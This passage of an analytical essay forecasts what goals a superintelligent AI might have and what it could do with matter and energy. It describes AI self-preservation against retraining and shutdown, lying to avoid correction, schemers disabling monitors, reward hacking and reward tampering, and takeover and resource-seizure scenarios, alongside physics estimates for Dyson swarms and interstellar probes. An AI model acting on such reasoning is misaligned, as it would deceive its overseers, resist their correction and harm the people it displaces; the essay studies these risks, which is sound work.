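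If the agent had a decisive advantage, however, an attempt to take the world's resources might carry almost no risk, and the reply would succeed. The agent would gain only a tenth of a percentage point, so even a slight concern for humans might stop it.

A goal that is easy to satisfy today can be hard to keep satisfied for a long time. Suppose a system wants to keep a reading at its maximum for 10,000 years, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that an accident will permanently end this. The system can expect the reading to stay at its maximum for about 1,000 years, a tenth of what it wants. If taking over the world would remove the danger completely, the system should try whenever its chance of success is better than about one in ten, even though the reading is already at its maximum.

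### Impatient and local goals

If an impatient agent discounts the future by 5% a year, a payoff in *t* years counts for 1/1.05ᵗ of its full value. A payoff a century away counts for about 0.76%, so the agent has little reason to start projects that take centuries, unless the payoff is enormous. If its utility is proportional to its resources, having 10¹⁰ times its present resources in a hundred years is worth about 76 million times as much to it as having its present resources now. It would prefer the larger amount as long as the wait was shorter than about 470 years.

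Impatience restrains an agent much more if the goal is also satiable. With a utility of R/(R + 1) and a start at R = 1, the most the agent could gain a century from now is 0.5 units, which counts for less than 0.004 today. The system that wants a perfect reading also has much less reason to gamble if it discounts the future by 5% a year. With the same 0.1% annual risk of an accident, it can already expect about 98% of the maximum, so a gamble is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 98%.

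An agent's impatience does not protect against a quick seizure of resources. Waiting a week for a prize reduces its value to the agent by less than 0.1%. Punishment in 20 years carries only about 38% of the weight of immediate punishment, so threats of distant consequences deter an impatient agent less than a patient one.

A local goal concerns only one place or period. The agent may still want outside resources to defend what it cares about, but we can put a limit on how much they are worth to it. For example, suppose a system wants to keep one greenhouse at 20°C for a year and has a 98% chance of succeeding. Controlling all the power stations in the world could raise that chance by at most two percentage points, and a backup generator might raise it by 1.9, so we would expect the system to want a generator. But if the owners decide to demolish the greenhouse, the system could lose nearly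 everything it values, so it has a strong reason to oppose them. Once the year is over, it has no reason to preserve itself.

### Rules and mixtures of motives

Some agents may follow rules that forbid certain actions regardless of the benefit. Such an agent can still want information, money and its own survival, but it will look for permitted ways to get them. What it does therefore depends on exactly what the rules forbid.

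Suppose an agent has learned not to lie, and its operators plan to retrain it in a way that would make it lie a hundred times. It could prevent this by lying once now. If its rule applies only to its next action, it will tell the truth and accept retraining. If it has instead learned to minimise the total number of lies it ever tells, it will lie. The second kind of agent has the usual reason to protect its goals, although it looks just as honest as the first in ordinary conditions.

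Rules about risk raise a similar problem. A rule against every action that might cause harm would forbid nearly everything, so a usable rule needs a threshold. If the agent may take any step with less than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, it could carry out a plan of 1,000 steps that each have a 0.09% chance. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. Applying the same limit to the whole plan would rule out this plan.

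Real systems may have several motives at once, and a small one can dominate when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent's utility is

U(R) = R/(R + 1) + R/1,000,000

At R = 1, the second term contributes one part in half a million, and in everyday decisions the agent will seem perfectly satiable. But if it wins 10¹⁰ times its resources, the second term is worth 10,000, so it will gamble everything for about a one in 20,000 chance of winning that much. This is a case of what Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

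Motives don't have to add up in this way. If an agent judges each outcome by whichever of its motives is worst served, no number of paperclips can make up for a failure on the other motive. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a system trades off its motives as well as what they are.

### Two ways to train the wrong goal

Even if developers can't read a system's goal, they know what they rewarded in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's preferences. Reward hacking means exploiting this mismatch to get a high reward.

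Thorstad gives two examples. One agent received a reward for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, with a reward based on the height of the red brick's top when the agent let go. It learned to turn the red brick on end and drop it. Language models do something similar when their reward is based on people's ratings. Developers first train a second model to predict the ratings, and the language model then often produces text that this predictor scores very highly but people think is bad.

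Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is exactly right. An agent learns a goal that earns high rewards in training but differs from the intended one in new situations. This happened with the CoinRun player that ran past the coin. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest wood where trees were abundant, then cut down the whole forest in a different environment.

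We can tell reward hacking from misgeneralisation by asking whether the trainer's own reward function would have scored the behaviour highly. It would have for the bucket, but not for the hoard of keys. A forecaster trying to predict reward hacking should therefore look for ways to raise the measurement without doing the task, while one trying to predict misgeneralisation should look for things that always accompanied success in training but might stop doing so later.

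Thorstad accepts that both problems will occur to some degree, but he expects the range of wrong generalisations to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. He also points out that many of the examples come from very simple systems, and that none comes close to a goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity. This is a fair point about how bad the errors are so far, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would have options that no earlier system had in training.

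### Which motives training would select

The behavioral selection model, which dates from a 2025 post, is an attempt to predict motives from the training process. As the follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains, the model treats a system as a set of "cognitive patterns", which are roughly whatever inside it drives its choices. The forecaster traces the consequences of each pattern's actions in training and asks which patterns would do most to get themselves selected. Those are the patterns most likely to be in control in deployment, when people put the system to use. Three kinds do well:

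- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want influence in deployment because it would give them long-term power, which they could use for almost any long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happened to work in training, such as flattering users or writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

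At their best, schemers, reward-seekers and kludges behave identically in training, because they all do whatever it rewards most, but they behave differently afterwards. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it or influence how people train its successors. A competent reward-seeker would try whatever new ways of getting reward became available. A kludge would probably not pursue an unprecedented strategy well, because its motives fit only the situations it trained in.

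Good behaviour in training can't settle whether a network is a kludge or a schemer. If a forecaster thought beforehand that a kludge was five times as likely, and both would have scored equally well, she should still think so afterwards. Her starting estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as a judgement about which motives are simpler for a network to learn.

The model is more informative about motives that would have scored worse. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a motive's influence grows in proportion to the reward it earns in each round of training, and that an honest motive earns 2% less per round than a cheating one because it doesn't lead the system to exploit faulty tests. After 500 rounds, the honest motive's influence relative to the cheating one falls to 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1/24,000, of its starting value. If the tests have no faults, the honest motive loses nothing. We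 may therefore learn more about a system's motives from the quality of the tests than from its scores.

The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out important causes. A system may change its motives by reflecting on them, and the author thinks this could be the dominant influence. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection among our distant ancestors, and AI systems could develop something similar once they have better memory and can communicate with other copies. A forecast based on training may then become less reliable the longer the system is in use.

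### An agent that wants its own reward

This selection may produce an agent that wants the reward signal itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied what such an agent would do if it could alter its own inputs. Their agents resemble AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser that no computer could run. They placed a "delusion box" between each agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program this box to replace any observation with another. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can make the box show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

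At first the agent may not be sure that it has such a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r* the average reward it could expect if it had the box but didn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since rewards never exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it will try something else once it is 67% sure. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure. Like the satiable agent, it has less reason to try something else when it is already doing well.

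Ring and Orseau found that an agent whose goal was to observe a particular result would also use the box, to show itself that result. An agent whose goal was to predict its observations correctly would use it to show itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge had no lasting use for the box, since it would learn nothing more about the world from observations it had written itself.

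Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program was a "simpleton" that always set the reward to 0. The original agent could give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its code survived, so its best policy was the same as that of an agent whose only goal was to preserve its code. They argue from this special case but expect the result to hold more widely. They add that an agent whose goal is to observe a particular result might look for a safe place to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

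Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) considered how an agent might come to want the reward signal itself. Cohen and Hutter describe their example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the number through a camera. The agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A rational agent would consider it plausible that either one determines its reward, and would test this if it could do so easily, perhaps by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, so from then on it would try to control what the camera sees.

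This scenario could happen even if the operators never gave a wrong reward, but only if the agent lacked strong built-in convictions about which explanation is right and could interfere with its own feedback. Cohen and Hutter expect that such an agent would never stop trying to make the camera more likely to keep seeing a 1. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that people would have no energy left for growing food. This conclusion assumes that the agent could gain that much power and would beat humans in a direct contest.

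According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now, because operators who noticed what it was doing might turn it off. It might do useful work for a long time just to preserve its chance to tamper with the reward.

Whether a superintelligence that wants reward would fight for control depends on how much it values reward in the distant future. If it wants a perfect reward reading forever and values every year equally, even a tiny annual risk of losing that reading leaves it with almost none of what it wants, so it has little to lose by fighting. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, the earlier calculation applies, and it would fight only if it was almost sure to win.

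Training also might not produce such an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a simple agent may associate high rewards with actions that satisfy people, but argues that a more intelligent agent could recognize that the two are distinct. Under the selection model, however, capable systems could have other motives.

### Removing the reason to tamper

An agent trained with rewards need not judge its future by the rewards it will receive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports work by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that distinguishes three kinds of agent. Suppose a cleaning robot's present utility function counts clean rooms, and the robot could rewrite it to give every room the maximum score. A "hedonistic" robot judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the change. An "ignorant" robot ignores the change, so it is indifferent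 to it and might make it by accident. A robot that judges the future by its present utility function declines to make the change, because that would lead to fewer clean rooms.

*The Veto Variable* notes that the third design makes self-modification harmless. But the robot might protect a badly chosen function as firmly as a well-chosen one, even from owners who wanted to correct it.

Bill Hibbard proposed a related solution, in which an agent's utility depends on its model of the world rather than directly on its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares this with a person who rejects artificial pleasure because she currently cares about things such as her health and relationships. Covering the camera wouldn't help such an agent, since it would know that the world behind the cover hadn't changed. But the agent needs an accurate model. A person who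 mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

### Whether understanding morality brings good motives

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reports that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that people can give the right goals to language agents more reliably than to reinforcement learning agents. In a language agent, the user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model generates a plan to achieve it, and other software carries out the plan.

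Thorstad uses their work to answer fears about misspecified goals. These fears make sense if engineers have to write a goal as a crude formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand human instructions so badly. Language models already show considerable moral understanding, so they are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. He gives the example of GPT-4o, which refused to give people tumours as a way to cure cancer faster.

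The argument deals well with one danger. A system that understands what people mean is less likely to do something terrible by taking an instruction too literally. But a system can understand an instruction without wanting to carry it out. A con artist knows what his victims expect of an honest man, and he uses this knowledge to rob them.

A fitness-seeker and a schemer would both need to understand human morality to score well in training. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to be sincere or scheming, and that either kind would give the right answer to a moral question 99% of the time. After hearing the right answer, she should still think the two equally likely. She would learn more from seeing how the system acts when doing the right thing would mean giving up something it wants and it believes nobody will find out what it did, though such situations are hard to arrange.

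Language models are also not entirely distinct from reinforcement learning agents, because developers train them with reinforcement learning too. The follow-up on the selection model observes that current AIs often hack their rewards, which suggests that understanding a task is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Moral knowledge may still affect motives. Training on human writing might instil some of the concern for others that the writing expresses, but showing this would require evidence about the model's motives beyond its good answers.

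### Whether intelligence itself could change the goals

A sufficiently intelligent system might reconsider a bad goal for itself. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for danger relies on two meanings of "intelligence". A system that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

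Müller and Cannon give the example of a hugely improved Go program. People who fear it suppose that it could realise it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they assume it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary, because a program that can think about its power supply should also be able to think about whether the game matters.

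In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström replies that the program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" refers to something else, such as the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone would break them and still not care.

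On this view, the line isn't arbitrary, because the program can judge a new final goal only by its present one, as the paperclip-maker does when it considers ecosystems.

An objective morality might supply another standard, but Häggström explains that this would require three contested claims to be true. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to move it to act on them. Kant thought that greater rationality brought better moral motivation, while Hume denied it. Someone who gave each claim an independent probability of one half would put the chance that all three are true at one in eight.

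Humans might not be safe even from a superintelligence that obeyed morality. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the superintelligence might turn all available matter into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

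Human history isn't reassuring either. Armstrong points out that great scientists ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few did evil things. *General Purpose Intelligence* also mentions a proposal that certain moral systems are attractors, which any AI would move towards from a wide range of starting points. Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents could exist, so it doesn't rule out such attractors. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers often show only that hostile AI is possible and then treat it as likely.

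Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything else. That assumption is reasonable for a system whose only goal is to win at Go, but doubtful for a kludge, whose motives may conflict. A kludge has no single goal by which to judge those motives, so reflection could change what it pursues. Müller and Cannon's challenge is therefore strongest for the messy systems that training may well produce. But it gives us no reason to expect that their reflection would lead to human morality, since a system might settle a conflict between flattering people and scoring well on tests without considering anyone's welfare.

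The first of the three candidate goals, computing pi, has no ceiling, so a system with that goal might gamble for power even at tiny odds of success. It could also have behaved perfectly in training as a schemer. The system that wants a high score is a reward-seeker, and how dangerous it is depends mainly on how long it wants the score to last and how heavily it discounts the future. The instruction-following system's behavior depends on whether it treats its limits as rules for its own actions or as outcomes it tries to secure, and it may understand those limits without caring about them.

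## Estimating what it could do with matter and energy

Physics limits how much matter and energy a system could obtain and what it could do with them, whatever its goal. It helps to work out these limits before asking what a particular agent would choose.

### Counting in doublings

People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. If industry can build more industry, we can compare these figures by counting how many times energy use would have to double to get from P₀ to P₁:

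n = log₂(P₁/P₀)

The sunlight reaching Earth carries 8,500 times the energy people now use, which is about 13 doublings. The Sun's total output is 19 trillion times present use, or about 44 doublings.

| Time per doubling | To all sunlight reaching Earth | To the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | About 330 years | About 1,100 years |
| 4 years | 52 years | 176 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
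| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the exact size of the final amount. If the Sun were a thousand times brighter, an industry that doubled every year would need only ten more years to use all its light.

Growth has to slow down once industry spreads to other stars. The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, so using them all would take about 38 further doublings, but light needs roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed is proportional to the cube of its age, so it doubles each time the age increases by 26%. That takes 260 years if the sphere is 1,000 years old, and 260,000 years if it is a million years old.

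### How fast industry could double

Factories can't multiply quickly today because they need workers, and workers can't be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and operate robots. He assumes no other new technology, so his estimate is conservative for a superintelligence. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors would have a strong reason to build more.

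Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting might list electricity, ore and machining. If robots supply the labour, the economy can make all its own inputs, and a method devised by von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which it could expand. Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction times. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

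Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist now and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If every later doubling took a year, energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth after about 17 years instead of 13.

Present robot production offers a rough check. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a surge in demand multiplied growth rates by 1.4 to 2.2, and people ran all of that production. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach ten million a year in less than five years, which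 fits Binder's forecast of tens of millions within a few years. But a small industry can grow by taking parts and workers from the rest of the economy, and the economy as a whole can't, so rapid growth in robot production is weak evidence that the whole economy could grow rapidly.

Binder's replies to sceptics are most convincing for the first few doublings of output. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, output could grow 20-fold (a little more than four doublings) before labour ran short, and by then someone would probably have automated the rest. He also points out that mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. But if minerals became 100 times harder to extract, mining the same amount would take as much effort as the whole economy does now. The tables are therefore better evidence about how an industrial expansion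 would begin than about an economy thousands of times larger than today's. Binder expects new technology to speed up growth and make the tables obsolete within a few doublings.

Governments might also slow the expansion. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, estimates roughly one doubling a year even under heavy regulation. This seems optimistic, since a government could forbid the factories, but Binder expects some other country would then allow them and become much richer.

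The fastest possible doubling time with better technology is unknown. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, uses the rate at which living things multiply as an upper bound. A commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a machine can go. David Manheim criticised the essay's estimate of what AI could achieve by directing human workers. The estimate assumes that worker quality follows a bell curve, and he thinks it could be far too low if the best workers are many times better than average.

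### Computing and waste heat

A superintelligence would probably use much of its energy for computing. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. All the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second, and the Sun's whole output could power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷.

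A computer can avoid most erasures, however. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a reversible computer stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards until it returns to its original state. In principle, it uses energy only to set up the input and write the output. But errors still occur, and correcting them is irreversible, so no system could compute for ever with a finite supply of energy.

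A system whose goal was to compute pi would need somewhere to store the decimal digits, which take about 3.3 bits each. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom to represent 0 and 1 could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. If the calculation were reversible, so that only writing the digits used energy, and the digits were written at 300 K, the Sun's output could fill a diamond with the mass of Mercury in about two minutes. Real calculations would use far more energy, but a system that had to keep every digit might still run out of matter before it ran out of sunlight.

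Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that depends on its surface area *A* and its temperature:

P = σAT⁴

Since σ is a constant, the temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the power. If Earth absorbed 10% more power, its temperature would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. Earth radiates to space like an object at about 255 K, and its surface averages about 288 K, so the warming would be roughly 6 to 7 degrees. The calculation leaves out melting ice, extra water vapour and other changes that would probably add to the warming.

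Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A tenth of that is 600 times current human energy use, so an industry powered by nuclear reactors would release that much heat after its energy use had doubled about nine times from today's level. Solar panels add less heat because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But if perfect collectors covered the whole planet, they would also absorb the 30% of sunlight that Earth now reflects, warming the planet by about 24 to 27 degrees Celsius.

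At one doubling a year, waste heat could become a serious problem within a decade. A system indifferent to life on Earth could continue for longer, but erasing each bit would take more energy as the planet warmed, and its machines would eventually overheat. If it wanted much more power than Earth receives, it would do better to put its machines in space.

### Taking Mercury apart

One way to estimate what a superintelligence could do with matter and energy is exploratory engineering, Drexler's term for working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg take this approach, and assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

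Their plan is to build a Dyson swarm, which is many separate collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light. The material would come from Mercury. An initial square kilometre of solar panels on its surface would power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where other machines would make it into more collectors. These would beam power back to Mercury for further mining.

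Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and that half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors. They allow five years to process each batch and put it in orbit. On these assumptions, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in just over 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

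This schedule doesn't account for heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Mercury's rock and iron would melt at around 2,000 K, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, which has the highest melting point of any material, melts at about 4,000 K.

The temperature the machinery can stand limits how much power it can use. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the machines waste as much energy as they put into lifting, the job takes about 53 years at 4,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 K.

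A swarm might not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for iron collectors 0.5 millimetres thick, but they think the most likely design is a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a stiffer frame. Removing the outer 1% of Mercury would take about 1.7% of the energy needed to remove all of it, or 14 years at 2,000 K, and would provide enough material for collectors 0.005 millimetres thick. Heat makes the 31-year schedule for the whole planet implausible, but a system might still capture most of the Sun's output within decades or centuries.

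### Sending probes to other galaxies

With that much power, a system could also send out self-copying probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator that would land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever it needed, including more probes. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980.

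A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate each probe, but the probe would have to carry a rocket to slow down at its destination. If the rocket's effective exhaust speed is *u*, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass is

m₀/m₁ = exp( artanh(v/c) / (u/c) )

where *v* is the speed it has to lose and *c* is the speed of light. A fission rocket with an exhaust speed of about 4% of the speed of light would need a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light.

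| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times are based on a swarm that converts a third of the Sun's output into useful power and a launcher that wastes half of that power. Launching the fission probes takes about 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules, and about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules a second would reach them. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would need about 900 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Even the fastest probes could reach only some galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying the others away too quickly.

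Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a collision with a tiny grain could destroy a probe. To expect one probe to arrive, a system has to launch

R = exp(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. They calculate that R is about 31 for the most distant galaxies and allow 40 probes for each. If the dust were ten times as dense, R would be about 7 × 10¹⁴. Rocket efficiency matters in a similar way, because a fission rocket with a 10% slower exhaust would have to start with more than four times the mass.

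The launcher could be just as difficult to build. Even if its barrel were as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun, a probe would have to accelerate at about 9,500 times Earth's gravity to leave it at half the speed of light. A small solid object might survive this, but the launcher could be a bigger project than the probes.

These problems affect plans for distant galaxies much more than plans for nearby stars. Even with ships much slower than light, a civilisation could spread through the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

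### Waiting for a colder universe

A system might also gather resources and then leave them unused for a very long time, because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature and the universe is cooling. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, but Sandberg and colleagues expect the temperature to fall to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then be used to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as now. At that temperature, the energy in Earth's mass would be enough for more computing than anyone could do today by converting all the mass in the observable universe to energy.

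Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations have already expanded and are now waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. The hypothesis requires, among other things, that such civilisations arose long before us, can coordinate their members and can defend what they own.

The gain from waiting is enormous, but spread over 1.4 trillion years it is only about five billionths of a percent a year. An agent that discounted the future at a higher rate would not wait. A patient agent would not wait either if its yearly risk of losing everything was more than about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation could pause its minds so that it didn't experience the delay, but it would still face the risk of theft or accident while paused.

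Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to the physics. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of a computer's memory and into something else. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume it must go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of things at different temperatures, which can absorb it instead.

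For example, an engine that runs on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cold body. It can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. If their entropy is *S* at the start and S_max at the end, measured in natural units, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / ln 2

The temperature of space doesn't appear in this formula, so the system gains nothing by waiting. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. It could then exploit the remaining difference between its matter, at temperature T_R, and the colder background, at temperature T. In a simple model, the number of erasures this allows is proportional to

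T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

If the matter is at 30 K and space is at 3 K, this quantity is 6.7. If the civilisation waits until space has cooled to 0.03 K, it is 992, about 150 times as much. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even this advantage would survive in a more realistic model of the universe. They add that cooling gives a civilisation another reason to expand, because the civilisation could turn otherwise worthless matter into containers for background radiation and later use the radiation to absorb disorder.

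Their objection seems right for a universe still full of hot stars and cold gas. But both sides expect a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible to first take control of a great deal of matter. They disagree about whether it would then remain idle.

### Turning inward

Other civilisations might lose interest in distant matter altogether. Armstrong and Sandberg mention John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently advanced civilisations invariably leave our universe. They find it hard to believe that every civilisation, and every group within each one, would make the same choice, whatever its values.

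That is a good objection to a claim about all aliens, but a single superintelligence built on Earth could still turn inward. Some systems have a practical reason to stay small, because communication over long distances is slow. In a civilisation that filled a supercluster of galaxies, a message could take 326 million years to cross it. If each step of a calculation depended on the results of all the others, most of that territory would be nearly useless for that calculation.

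Ring and Orseau's agents, which can use a delusion box to alter their own observations, also focus inward in a sense, though they might still take outside resources to protect the box.

### What an empty sky shows

If spreading through space is so easy, we might expect to see signs that someone has done it. The lack of such signs is known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder to explain by counting the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They count about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light.

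One might conclude that advanced systems don't expand. But suppose that *N* civilisations had time to become visible to us, and that each independently had a probability *p* of doing so. The probability that we would see none of them is

P(empty sky) = (1 − p)ᴺ

If N is 1,000, the chance of an empty sky is above 5% only if *p* is less than about 0.3%. If N is 0, the sky is certain to be empty and we learn nothing about *p*. An empty sky may therefore mean that advanced civilisations rarely arise, in which case it would tell us little about what a superintelligence built on Earth would do.

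*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) also argues that fast expansion is hard to see coming. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away expands at 90% of the speed of light. Its first light takes a billion years to reach us, and its probes arrive only 111 million years later. At half the speed of light, the probes would arrive a billion years after the light, giving us nine times as long to notice them. When visible civilisations expand quickly, there are few places outside their territory from which anyone can see them. In the model, if they expand at more than about 75% of the speed of light, an observer like us is more likely to see none of them than to see any.

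In the model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until they meet one another. Advanced life is assumed to arise only after several very unlikely steps. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all in time *T* is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future, so humans look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so life like ours can arise only early.

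"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These figures are much less certain than the argument about light and probes. They depend on treating our own date as typical of when grabby civilisations begin, and on the number of hard steps, which could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12.

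Expansion could also be slow or quiet. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, so those that last may grow slowly. Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) considers whether conspicuous species tend to be destroyed, or whether intelligent species keep quiet because they fear this. Neither idea is specific to machines, but a superintelligence unsure whether it had rivals in space might keep quiet for the same reason.

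*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) applies similar reasoning to automated industry. It argues that an empty sky suggests that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but doesn't rule out machines that spread without leaving such obvious signs. It recommends looking for weak traces and alien artefacts, for example on the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg also think that taking over the cosmos secretly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, since we probably wouldn't notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy.

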